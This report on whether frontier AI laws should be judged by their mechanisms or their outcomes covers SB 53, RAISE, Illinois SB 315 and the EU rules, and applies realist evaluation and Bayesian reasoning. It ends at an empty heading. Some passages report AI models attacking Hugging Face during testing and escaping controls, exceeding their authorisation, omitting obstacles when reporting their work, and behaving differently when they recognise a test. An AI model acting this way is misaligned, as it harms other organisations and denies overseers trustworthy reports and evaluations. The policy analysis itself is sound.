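# Judging frontier AI rules by their mechanisms or by their outcomes when causal evidence is missing

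## Frontier AI rules and the missing evidence about their effects

A frontier AI rule is a law or official code that places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. This report covers four: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the European Union's duties for general-purpose models with the Code of Practice that spells them out, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE), and Illinois' Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). They aim mainly at rare and very large harms. Nobody has shown whether any of them has made such harm less likely, but legislators still have to decide whether to keep, tighten, copy or repeal them. They can keep a rule if the steps through which it should work are plausible and visibly happening, or they can require evidence that it has reduced harm.

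### What the rules require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and most of its duties took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers have heavier duties if they and their affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), these large developers must write, implement and publish a safety framework that states how they assess and limit catastrophic risk from their models. The framework must also explain how the company protects the weights of unreleased models (the numerical parameters that store what a model has learned) and how it governs internal use of those models. Every developer covered by the law, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it deploys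 a new model and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law bars retaliation against employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers largely choose how to limit that risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes this arrangement as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to check what they claim.

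SB 53 is the smaller successor of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it omits the earlier bill's requirements for a full shutdown capability, yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, as well as its penalties tied to the cost of computing. In November 2026 a panel of four experts convened by Newsom recommended measures similar to several of these: independent audits, a 48-hour reporting deadline and a power for officials to order an emergency shutdown. It also recommended state safety standards, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Newsom wants them to pass his draft within 30 days, before he leaves office, as Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within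 30 Days* reported on 26 November. If they do, California will have tightened its law at about the time the Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual summary of incidents, due by 1 January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act took longer to finalise. The legislature approved it in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and she signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its thresholds and most of its duties match California's, but New York has set up more oversight. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, DIGIT, will oversee the act. It opened a registration portal on 10 November. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that large developers will also have to send DIGIT a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal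 use of models. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks.

Illinois became the third state to adopt such rules when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, described it as modelled on the Californian and New York measures. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main addition is a requirement for independent audits, which legislators in California and New York had considered and dropped.

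The European Union acted first, adopting its AI Act in 2024. The Act's duties have applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Act as adopted let the European Commission fine providers for breaches from 2 August 2026. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models above 10²⁵ computing operations, must assess and reduce that risk. Providers can show that they meet the Act's duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, whose chapter on safety and security is the part that resembles the American laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, current to June 2026, finds that the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any American state law.

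| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a critical incident | Outside audit or evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Optional; the developer discloses whether it used one |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 | Varies with severity, under the Code | The Act does not mandate one |
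| New York, RAISE | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Optional; the developer discloses whether it used one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Mandatory |

Despite these differences, CSIS found the same four duties in all nine texts: have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the model's risks, and take measures against them. It also found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what the companies already did became law. There is no comprehensive federal statute. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies agreed to a voluntary accord, which CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes as a nonbinding pledge of self-regulation. An executive order of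 December 2025 had already set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Repeal or federal override is therefore as real a possibility as stricter rules.

### The chain from rule to harm

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, distinguishes three things one can measure about a rule. Activities are what the authorities do, such as adopting rules, hiring staff, opening portals and bringing cases. Behaviour is what the regulated companies do in response. Outcomes are changes in the problem that led to the rule. A frontier AI rule protects people only if the authorities' activities change how companies behave and that change improves outcomes.

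The duty to explain how a company protects its unreleased weights shows the difference between activity, behaviour and outcomes. The legislature passes the law and the attorney general stands ready to enforce it, which is activity. The developer's behaviour changes if the law works as intended: it writes down its security measures, finds them weaker than it would like and improves them. The outcome comes only later, when a thief who would have copied the weights fails to, and an attack using the stolen model is prevented. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. An attorney general may never look at the documents. A developer may publish a careful description of security it already had, or may strengthen its defences against a kind of intruder who was never going to come.

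Incident reporting works less directly. A company files a report after an incident, so the report can only help with later ones. For that to happen, someone at the Office of Emergency Services or DIGIT has to read it, recognise a pattern, and warn other developers or persuade legislators, who then have to respond effectively. Ziosi and her co-authors base much of the case for SB 53 on the expectation that the law will produce evidence about AI risks and that this evidence will improve later policy. On this account, part of the law's benefit would come through future rules.

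Outsiders can observe less at each step between a rule and the harm it is meant to prevent. Anyone can check that a portal is open or a framework is online. In most cases, only the developer's staff know whether the framework changed a decision to release a model. A prevented attack leaves no record at all. Coglianese holds that the best indicators of a regulation's success are almost always those that track the ultimate problem. That is hard to dispute where such indicators exist, as they do for road deaths or air pollution. For catastrophic harm from AI, most of the available indicators track early steps, such as whether a framework is online.

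No causal estimate of these rules' effect on harm exists, partly because few developers fall under them. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Few jurisdictions have such rules, and the same companies operate in most of them. New York's RAISE Act applies to a covered model that a company deploys even partly in the state, wherever its headquarters are, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. It is therefore hard to find similar developers outside the rules for comparison. The American laws count only disasters with dozens of casualties or a billion dollars of damage, which are so rare that a year without one is very weak evidence about the rules' effect. New York's and Illinois' rules also start on the same day, a year after California's, and all of them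 build on practices that leading companies had begun to adopt voluntarily. If developers become more careful in 2027, any of these laws or the voluntary practices could be the reason.

### Two standards and two errors

People judging frontier AI rules can look for two kinds of evidence. Outcome evidence shows that harm, or the risk of it, is lower than it would have been without the rule. The trend in harm is not enough to show this, because harm also changes for other reasons. For example, AI-related harm could rise every year despite an effective rule because models become more capable and more people use them. Mechanism evidence shows that the steps by which a rule should reduce harm are taking place, for example that developers test for the dangers they list or that a failed test delays a release.

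The *mechanism standard* is the policy of keeping a rule if its intended mechanism is credible and observers can see it operate. The *outcome standard* is the policy of adopting or keeping a rule only if outcome evidence supports it. The choice between them matters much less when good outcome evidence is available. They differ mainly on what to do until then, which may take years for frontier AI.

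The mechanism standard has two parts: the mechanism must be credible, and it must be seen to operate. As of December 2026, one can assess only the credibility of Illinois' audits and of RAISE, because neither law has taken effect. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months and the European duties for sixteen, so there is at least some conduct to examine under each.

A legislature can keep a rule that does not work (*false retention*) or refuse or repeal one that does (*false rejection*). Here a rule "works" if it lowers harm or the probability of harm, whether or not the reduction justifies the rule's burdens. Suppose Illinois' auditors visit every large developer and write thorough reports, but the audits never change how anyone handles a dangerous model. Under the mechanism standard, the legislature might well keep the audits for decades unless it checks whether they change what developers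 do. Now suppose instead that one audit leads a developer to close a gap through which a model would have escaped its controls. Because the escape never happens, nobody can show that the audit prevented it, and under the outcome standard the legislature repeals the audits for lack of proof.

Each standard tends toward one kind of error but can also produce the other. An incautious user of the outcome standard could keep a useless rule because a few years happened to be quiet. People using the mechanism standard can wrongly reject a rule that works in ways they can't observe. This might happen with a security requirement if developers have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret.

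Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities advance quickly, but evidence about risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench interventions that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Entrenching an ineffective intervention is false retention, at least once it has been in place for a while. Waiting too long is false rejection of an effective rule that policymakers could have adopted. Ziosi and her co-authors state the dilemma in nearly the same terms and apply it to SB 53. The two accounts are less independent than they appear, because Stephen Clare was a lead writer of the international report and belonged to the Carnegie writing group, and Singer worked on both.

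### Risk, effect and the wording of a rule

In the dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, the evidence that arrives slowly is about risks, but one of the two dangers they name is that interventions will prove ineffective. Knowing more about the risks would not remove that danger, because evidence that a risk is real may not show whether a given rule reduces it.

Public argument often confuses whether a risk is real with whether the rules would reduce it. When Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen praised SB 315, in a statement that appears in FOX 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*, she spoke of safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". A catastrophe may be possible, and someone may be able to prevent it, even if audits and incident reports would not. Likewise, the attack on the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI's models carried out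 during a test, is strong evidence that models can break out of controls, but not by itself evidence of what a disclosure law does about it. Somebody who thinks catastrophic risk is exaggerated may make the opposite mistake and conclude that the rules are useless, though a person can doubt that anyone will use a stolen model to build a weapon and still accept that better security would stop the theft.

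*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his 2024 veto, argued that the science of AI is too immature for policymakers to insist on randomised trials or on harms that have already occurred, and that they should also accept modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison. This seems right for judging risk, since a disaster can be possible before one has happened. But such a broad notion of evidence can easily hide the difference between evidence that a risk exists and evidence that a rule reduces it. An adversarial test that shows a model giving real help with a pathogen doesn't show whether publishing the result makes misuse less likely. Of the kinds of evidence the report lists, historical comparison most readily addresses the effects of rules, because it can show whether past disclosure rules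 in other industries changed what companies did.

A decision about whether to keep a rule depends on both the size of the risk and whether the rule works. A larger risk makes discarding a rule that works more harmful, but it doesn't make the rule more likely to work. A good deal of the rhetoric for frontier AI rules depends on overlooking this.

The word "outcome" also causes confusion because it is used in two ways. Judging a rule by its outcomes means asking, after the fact, whether it reduced harm. A rule that *prescribes* outcomes requires a result and leaves the means open. For example, an emissions law can require a factory to fit a filter, or it can cap the factory's emissions. Researchers can judge either version by its outcomes by asking whether it reduced illness.

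Frontier AI legislation includes rules worded in terms of outcomes and rules that prescribe procedures. The version of New York's RAISE bill awaiting Governor Hochul's decision in autumn 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a standard that the Future of Privacy Forum noted was absent from California's SB 53. SB 53 prescribes documents, reports and internal channels. Although the New York bill was worded more in terms of outcomes, it would have been no easier to judge by its outcomes. Even if a court had ruled that a particular model was too dangerous to release, researchers would still not have known how much harm there would have been without the ban. So someone who thinks rules should be judged by their outcomes has no special reason to prefer laws worded this way, and a legislator who does prefer them can consistently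 judge them by their mechanisms.

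## Theory-based and realist evaluation

To judge a frontier AI rule by its mechanism, an evaluator must first say what the mechanism is. Evaluators of schools, prisons and public health schemes have worked on that problem since the 1970s, using an approach called theory-based evaluation. Their methods are the closest to a detailed version of the mechanism standard, but they require more attention to outcomes than this comparison suggests.

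### Programme theory and two ways to fail

A *programme theory* is an explicit account of the steps that lead from a rule to its intended result. Carol Weiss, an American sociologist, drew attention to such accounts in a 1972 textbook on evaluation. Huey Chen and Peter Rossi coined the term "theory-driven evaluation" in 1980. They contrasted it with "black box" evaluation, in which researchers measure whether a programme achieved its aim without learning what happened in between. Chen and Rossi wanted the theory to be specific to the problem. For someone evaluating a scheme against indiscipline in schools, knowing who holds authority there and how pupils influence each other is much more useful than a grand theory of delinquency.

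The evaluator writes down the steps by which the programme is supposed to work, ideally with the people who designed it and those who have to carry it out, and then looks for evidence on each one. For a duty to have a safety framework, the first step is that the developer names a dangerous capability and a level at which it would act. Its staff then test each new model for that capability and report any result above the level to someone with the authority to delay the release. That person delays it or orders extra safeguards, which stops someone who would have used the model to do harm. The evaluator needs interviews or internal records for the steps inside the company that outsiders cannot see. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the Treasury's guidance on evaluation, also recommends a "negative programme theory", which sets out all the reasons why the steps might not happen.

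This list helps to explain why a programme has no effect. Weiss distinguished *implementation failure*, in which people did not carry out the steps and so never tested the theory, from *theory failure*, in which they carried out the steps but the result still did not follow. A clear example of theory failure is an attempt to reduce household rubbish by collecting it less often. The authorities expected residents to throw away less, but residents produced as much rubbish as before and stored it at home between collections.

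Legislators cannot distinguish the two kinds of failure using figures on harm alone, but they should respond to each differently. If nobody at the responsible agency has time to read the frameworks, the legislature can pay for more staff. If officials read them closely and developers still release models they should have held back, more staff will not help, and the legislature should rewrite or repeal the duty.

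Implementation failures are harder to distinguish from theory failures in frontier AI rules, because the developers whose conduct the law aims to change also carry out most of what it requires. Suppose a developer gets an alarming test result and releases the model anyway. If its framework required a delay, the developer has broken a law such as SB 53, which requires developers to implement their frameworks, and this is an implementation failure. If the framework only required it to "consider" the result, the developer has complied. The law's theory has then failed, because it depended on companies writing commitments that would bind them. Defenders of a rule have a motive to call every failure an implementation failure, since this suggests that the rule would work if the state tried harder, so they should have to name the step that nobody carried out.

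### What realists mean by a mechanism

Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley set out a more demanding version of this approach in *Realistic Evaluation* (1997). They ask what works for whom, in what circumstances and how, rather than whether a programme works. In *Realist Evaluation* (2004), a shorter account, they argue that a programme offers people resources, and that it works or fails depending on how people interpret those resources and act on them. Realists call this process the *mechanism*.

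Pawson and Tilley use a school breakfast club to illustrate how one measure can work in several ways. The club might improve learning by feeding hungry children, by getting them to school before they can wander off, or by letting teachers spot the day's problems early. It might also give children unsupervised time to plan misbehaviour. Counting the breakfasts served doesn't show which of these is happening. Measures also differ in whether they need cooperation. Fluoride in the water supply protects the teeth of everyone who drinks it, whereas advice to brush twice a day works only on people who follow it. Disclosure rules for AI developers are like the advice, since they work only if they change a decision someone makes inside the company.

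Pawson and Tilley explicitly exclude a programme's components and the steps in its sequence from their definition of a mechanism. In the framework example, testing a model and delaying its release are steps. The mechanism is whatever makes a manager who would have released the model decide to wait. She may fear a penalty, or she may be unable to explain away a limit that her own company has published. So people can have plenty of evidence that the steps are taking place, which is mechanism evidence in the broad sense, and still not know the mechanism in the realist sense.

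The UK Government's *Supplementary Guide* on realist evaluation defines the mechanism as a programme's resources combined with people's response to them, but its gunpowder example doesn't fit this definition. The guide calls the spark the mechanism. However, somebody applies the spark to the powder, so the spark corresponds to the programme. People's response corresponds to the powder's capacity to explode, which the guide calls its "inner potential".

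A mechanism operates only in some contexts, just as gunpowder does not explode when damp. A *context-mechanism-outcome configuration* is a hypothesis that, in a given context, a programme triggers a given response in people and so produces a given outcome. The same measure can trigger opposite responses. In a later essay on crime prevention, Tilley suggested that this might explain the mixed results of mandatory arrest for domestic violence across American cities. Arrest tends to make some men ashamed and others angry, depending on the social conditions they live in.

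### Cameras in car parks

Pawson and Tilley's best-known example, closed-circuit television (CCTV) in car parks, comes from *Understanding Car Parks, Crime and CCTV* (Tilley, 1993), a Home Office study of schemes in six English towns and cities. Tilley listed nine ways in which a camera might reduce theft without physically blocking thieves. For example, the police might use it to catch thieves, or thieves might stay away because they fear that the tape will convict them. Drivers who feel safer might use the car park more, and their presence might deter thieves. Signs about the cameras might remind drivers to lock their cars.

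Which of these mechanisms matters depends on the car park. Catching one thief helps a lot if he commits most of the thefts, but hardly at all if hundreds of people commit one each. A commuter car park that is already full from half past eight until five has no room for extra customers whose presence might deter thieves. The mechanisms would also produce different patterns of theft. If thieves fear being recorded, cars in the cameras' blind spots should remain vulnerable, but if the signs have made drivers more careful, those cars should be safer too.

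In Lewisham, a traders' association ran three fixed cameras and one dummy in a station car park. The pictures were too poor to identify a face or a number plate, and after eighteen months they had led to no arrests. Yet recorded car crimes fell from 24 between April and July 1990 to six in the same months of 1991, just after the cameras were installed. Tilley argued that if the fall was real, removing offenders could not explain it. Either thieves overestimated the cameras or drivers took more care. Results in Bradford were similar. In the year after one multi-storey car park got cameras, thefts from cars there fell by 68% and thefts of cars by 43%, while both rose nearby. The cameras had led to no arrests, and there were no security staff nearby to send. But the car park had also been repainted and given better lighting, so the cameras may not explain the whole fall.

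The largest fall was in Hull, and it was also the least well explained. Thefts of cars at one car park dropped from 27 to 3 between comparable periods, and thefts from cars dropped from 38 to 9, while the figures for the city centre barely changed. Daytime use of the car park rose by only 8.5%, too little for extra passers-by to explain the falls. Tilley concluded that he did not know what about the cameras had worked.

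In Hartlepool, car parks with cameras did clearly better on thefts from cars for nine months, but then thefts there began to rise again. Pawson and Tilley later described how young people learn where town-centre cameras point and how long the police take to arrive. Some even staged fights in front of the cameras to waste police time. A mechanism that depends on what people believe can stop working when they learn that the belief is wrong. Similarly, a developer that fears the attorney general in a law's first year may stop worrying after several years without a case.

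The numbers in some of these car parks were small, and Tilley wrote that his study would "merely scratch at the issues". A later review published by the Home Office's Policing and Reducing Crime Unit found that CCTV reduced crime slightly overall. It worked best against vehicle crime in car parks and had little or no effect in city centres or on public transport. These findings support the claim that setting matters, but they don't confirm that deterrence was the mechanism.

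### Contribution analysis and when these methods suit

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed *contribution analysis* for situations in which a change has several possible causes and an experiment is impractical. It usually has six steps:

1. State the causal question and how much certainty the decision requires.
2. Write out the programme theory, with its assumptions and the rival explanations for the result.
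3. Collect the existing evidence on each step and each rival.
4. Assemble a "contribution story" and look for the points at which a sceptic would attack it.
5. Gather new evidence on those points.
6. Revise the story, and repeat the last steps if it is still weak.

The analysis ends in a contribution claim, a reasonable conclusion that the programme helped bring about the change. To make this claim, the evaluator needs evidence that people carried out the programme, that the expected steps followed and that other influences do not account for the change on their own. The Magenta Book describes the result as "an evidenced line of reasoning rather than definitive proof".

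If developers delay more releases in 2027, a contribution analysis of SB 53 would have to treat other laws and the companies' voluntary practices as rival explanations. Minutes in which managers discuss the Californian penalty before deciding to wait would support the claim that SB 53 contributed to the delays. But a rule can figure in a decision without making a difference to it, so a contribution claim can fall short of outcome evidence. If the European duties alone would have produced the same delay, California could have repealed its law without reducing safety. The Magenta Book also advises against contribution analysis when implementation or outcomes vary widely, which is a serious limitation here because the dozen or so developers largely choose their own safeguards.

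On theory-based methods in general, the guidance is more encouraging. It considers them particularly suitable when at least one of the following holds:

- Several policies act at the same time.
- The policy operates in a complex system, or officials keep changing it.
- Nobody can predict the outcomes at the outset.
- There is no suitable comparison group.
- Officials need to know whether the results would carry over to another place.

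Frontier AI rules fit most of this list. They are poorly suited to experiments, whose conditions include a stable intervention, a fast and large effect, and enough participants. The closest precedent in the official guidance is an electricity scheme meant to bring new entrants into the market for reserve capacity. According to the Supplementary Guide, the British government used realist evaluation to study how companies responded to the scheme. Evaluators had few companies to study and could not control who took part, so they judged an experiment unsuitable and instead examined how the companies made their decisions.

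Theory-based methods rarely give a single figure for the size of an effect. A legislature can use them to judge whether a duty probably changed what developers do, but it would struggle to weigh that change against the cost of compliance. The Magenta Book also says evaluators should rule out alternative causes and submit their work to outside scrutiny, so a plausible account of how a rule works is not enough.

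### A duty to report incidents, worked through

A duty to report AI incidents can illustrate realist hypotheses about a frontier AI rule. The three below are conjectures for an evaluator to test. Practitioners find it useful to give each configuration a short name, and these could be called the warning, the deadline and the blind eye.

The official theory is that the agency uses incident reports to warn other developers. The context is an agency whose staff understand the reports, and several developers whose systems share the same weakness. One developer reports that a model found a way around its access controls, and the agency alerts the others. The mechanism is the reaction of an engineer at a second company, who learns of the failure and realises that her own system could fail in the same way. She checks and closes the gap. The outcome is that the incident does not recur at companies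 that received the alert.

SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents could work even if no one at the state agency read the reports. The context is a developer whose safety staff have access to senior managers, and whose managers care about penalties and reputation. Managers who might have let an investigation drag on now expect to have to explain the incident to the state, and the safety staff have a stronger argument for getting the managers' attention. The company then finds the cause sooner and fixes it.

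In the third configuration, the reporting duty backfires. The context is a developer whose lawyers expect its reports to be used against it in lawsuits, and whose duty to report depends on what its staff have noticed and written down. Managers conclude that every recorded anomaly is a liability. They define "incident" narrowly, discourage written speculation about causes and put off buying better monitoring. Engineers learn less about their own models than they did before the law, and the same failures recur. This is worse than symbolic compliance, in which a company files thin reports and changes nothing else.

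| What an evaluator could examine | The warning | The deadline | The blind eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the agency | Rise at first, then fall for problems covered by an alert | Rise at first, then fall as the company fixes causes | Stay low or fall |
| Internal records of anomalies | Show new checks after an alert | Become more detailed and start earlier | Become fewer or vaguer |
| Repeats of the same failure | Fall at companies that received the alert | Fall at the company that had the incident | Continue or increase |
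| Incidents that outsiders notice first | Become a smaller share | Become a smaller share | Become a larger share |

The number of reports is the easiest of these to obtain but one of the least informative, because a low number could mean that developers have fixed their problems or that they have stopped looking for them. A summary of the reports filed would cover only the first row. To tell which explanation is right, an evaluator would need internal records or an independent source of incidents, such as discoveries by outside researchers.

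All three configurations could also hold at different companies at the same time. The duty might make one developer more careful and another more secretive, and an average across the two would show no effect. A legislature that repealed the duty because of that average would lose the benefit at the first company. It might do better to change the context at the second, for example by limiting the use of incident reports in lawsuits. Protection for employees who report dangers, which SB 53 already includes, should also make it harder for a company to deliberately ignore them.

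### Hidden mechanisms and the need for outcomes

Evaluators using realist methods still need outcome data to decide whether to keep a rule, because the mechanism itself is hidden. Pawson and Tilley compare a mechanism to the workings of a clock, which move the hands but stay out of sight. In Lewisham, nobody watched a thief notice a camera and walk away. Tilley inferred that deterrence was a likely explanation because recorded crime fell and there were no arrests. Without the crime figures, his only evidence of deterrence would have been the presence of three poor cameras, a dummy and some signs.

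The mechanism standard requires that observers can see the mechanism operate, which is difficult in frontier AI. Observers can see published frameworks and, sometimes, delayed releases, but they have to infer the reasoning behind these, and they usually need some outcome to do so. Every realist hypothesis also includes an outcome, as the third term of the context-mechanism-outcome configuration. The Supplementary Guide lists "there is no outcome data available" among the circumstances in which realist evaluation may be inappropriate.

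The guide's condition is compatible with the Treasury's advice to use theory-based methods where there is no comparison group, because lacking a comparison group is a different problem from lacking outcome data. Tilley had no matched car park to compare with Lewisham's, but he had a count of crimes before and after the cameras were installed. For catastrophic harm from AI, evaluators have neither a comparison group nor a useful count. The Treasury's advice therefore applies much better to questions about how a rule changes developers' conduct than to questions about how that conduct affects the risk of catastrophe.

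Advocates of outcome studies have often found theory useful. Chen and Rossi thought theory-driven experiments were possible and desirable. Bonell and colleagues, who favour randomised trials, reject the realists' hostility to experiments but agree with them that evaluators should study context and test the programme theory.

Realists give evaluators considerable freedom to choose which outcomes to measure, and this helps the mechanism standard. Pawson and Tilley draw no sharp line between a programme's immediate outputs and its later outcomes. For a scheme that gives away smoke alarms, they argue, evaluators may learn more about how and for whom it works from the number of alarms that people install properly and maintain than from long-term changes in fire deaths. By the same reasoning, an evaluator of incident reporting could measure repeated failures instead of waiting for a disaster. However,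 the smoke alarm is a favourable case, because people already know that a working alarm can wake a sleeping family. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how much a well-kept safety framework reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

### The charge that a flexible theory can fit anything

A critic can fairly ask what result would have counted against a theory with nine mechanisms for one camera, since a fall in thefts can be attributed to deterrence and a rise to an unsuitable context. The usual procedure strengthens this objection. *Methods in realist evaluation* (Renmans and Pleguezuelo, 2023) describes researchers going back and forth between theory and data whenever they uncover a new mechanism. According to BetterEvaluation's *Realist evaluation*, they finish by choosing the configuration that best explains the observed outcomes and revising the original theory if necessary. A briefing by TASO,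 a British centre for evidence on higher education, adds that realists do not predict how probable an outcome is, because human choices are only partly predictable, and can at best offer a plausible explanation. Pawson and Tilley write that the product of a realist evaluation is "never a pass/fail verdict".

The same flexibility could let supporters defend an AI rule against any evidence. For example, supporters of a reporting duty could take many reports as a sign of openness and few as a sign of safety.

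Realists can reply that their theories do sometimes fail. Pawson and Tilley's research cycle includes a stage at which evaluators ask whether the analysis has supported or refuted each theory, and rival theories imply different results. The car park evidence refuted the theories that Lewisham's cameras worked by putting thieves in prison and that Hull's worked by attracting crowds, and no adjustment could make either theory fit. Evaluators can also test a theory on fresh cases. An earlier evaluation had suggested four ways in which marking property might reduce burglary, and the Supplementary Guide describes how a researcher tested them in three isolated villages. Burglaries fell, and the evidence favoured deterrence over the other three. It also counted against the obvious explanation that the marks themselves reduced burglary, since Tilley notes that the publicity appeared to have done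 so.

This reply is partly right, but much depends on when evaluators commit to their predictions. Tilley wanted those who run a scheme to specify the mechanism and the expected pattern of outcomes first, then set up measurements to match. His own study of car parks could not meet that standard because, as Gill and Turbin point out, he applied the approach retrospectively. Gill and Turbin later used it to study cameras in shops. The Magenta Book now recommends that evaluators publish their plans before they collect outcome data and explain any later changes. Evaluators can still revise their theories, but readers can distinguish predictions made before the data from explanations added afterwards.

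Committing to predictions in advance matters more for frontier AI rules than for car parks, because the final outcome will rarely show that a theory is wrong. Even a successful prediction may be weak evidence if the same observation would have been likely under a useless rule. California has not yet published its first summary of incidents, so people who expect the reporting duty to work can still write down which pattern would persuade them that the duty has backfired.

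## How much an observed mechanism supports a rule

How strongly an observation supports a rule depends on how likely it would have been if the rule did nothing. A published safety framework and a cancelled release are both mechanism evidence, but the cancelled release is usually much stronger, because few developers will give up a product launch, while almost any will publish a document whether or not the law changes anything else.

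### Four grades of mechanism evidence

Observations differ in how far along a rule's programme theory they reach. At the lowest grade, a document exists; at the next, an activity such as a test takes place; at the third, someone changes a decision because of that activity; and at the highest, someone removes a hazard. OpenAI provides an example of each.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the document could exist without anyone at the company consulting it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September, is evidence of activity. It lists tests of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) by two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

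Outside testing is more informative when its results can contradict the developer's. The blogger thezvi describes such a case in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the documentation for two later models. OpenAI's own high-level tests of biological capabilities showed a slight decline, whereas the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. But any test can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, so its good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

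A test result appears to have led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but it had scored poorly on alignment tests. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it told users about its work.

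OpenAI may have come closest to removing a hazard by training its frontier models without live internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company restructured its research systems to do this after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. A model in training can't break into another company's systems if it has no way to reach them. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to escape, and a long record of failed attempts would be better evidence that the hazard is gone than a description of the barriers.

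A changed decision may leave the hazard in place. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after it held back GPT-6.1. According to the documentation that thezvi quotes, the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, which is close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring and containment in the meantime, so the delay may still have made people safer, but we can't infer that from the delay alone.

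Even when a company removes a hazard, a law may not be the reason. OpenAI cut off internet access after an embarrassing attack on another company, and it might have done the same if California had never passed SB 53. So an evaluator needs to know how far along the chain from rule to outcome an observation is, and how likely it would have been without an effective rule.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change someone's confidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

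posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds describe someone's confidence before and after the observation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the rule works divided by its probability if the rule does not work.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 0.30 probability that a frontier AI rule works. Her prior odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. She then learns that a developer has published a safety framework. The probability of publication is 0.98 if the rule works and still 0.90 if it doesn't, because publishing takes little effort and leading companies had begun to do it voluntarily. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09. Her odds rise to about 0.47, a probability of about 0.32.

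Now suppose she starts again from 0.30 and learns that the developer delayed a release this year because of a test result. The probability of such a delay is 0.30 if the rule works and 0.05 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 6, which raises her odds to 2.57 and her probability that the rule works to 0.72.

If she finds no such delay, the likelihood ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74, and the probability falls only to 0.24, because even an effective rule would usually produce no delay at a given developer in a given year. The developer might have had no alarming results, or might have fixed the problem before the planned release date.

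These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. The table adds two more observations with equally illustrative inputs. Each row starts from 0.30.

| Observation | Probability if the rule works | Probability if it does not | Confidence in the rule if observed | Confidence if known to be absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes a framework | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
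| An outside body tests the model | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| The developer delays a release because of a test result | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Minutes show that managers reversed a release because of the law | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

A probability of 0.72 that a rule works measures confidence that it works, not how much harm it prevents. *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) describes this kind of reasoning as a shift from "assessing impact" to "assessing confidence" about impact.

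### Hoop tests and smoking guns

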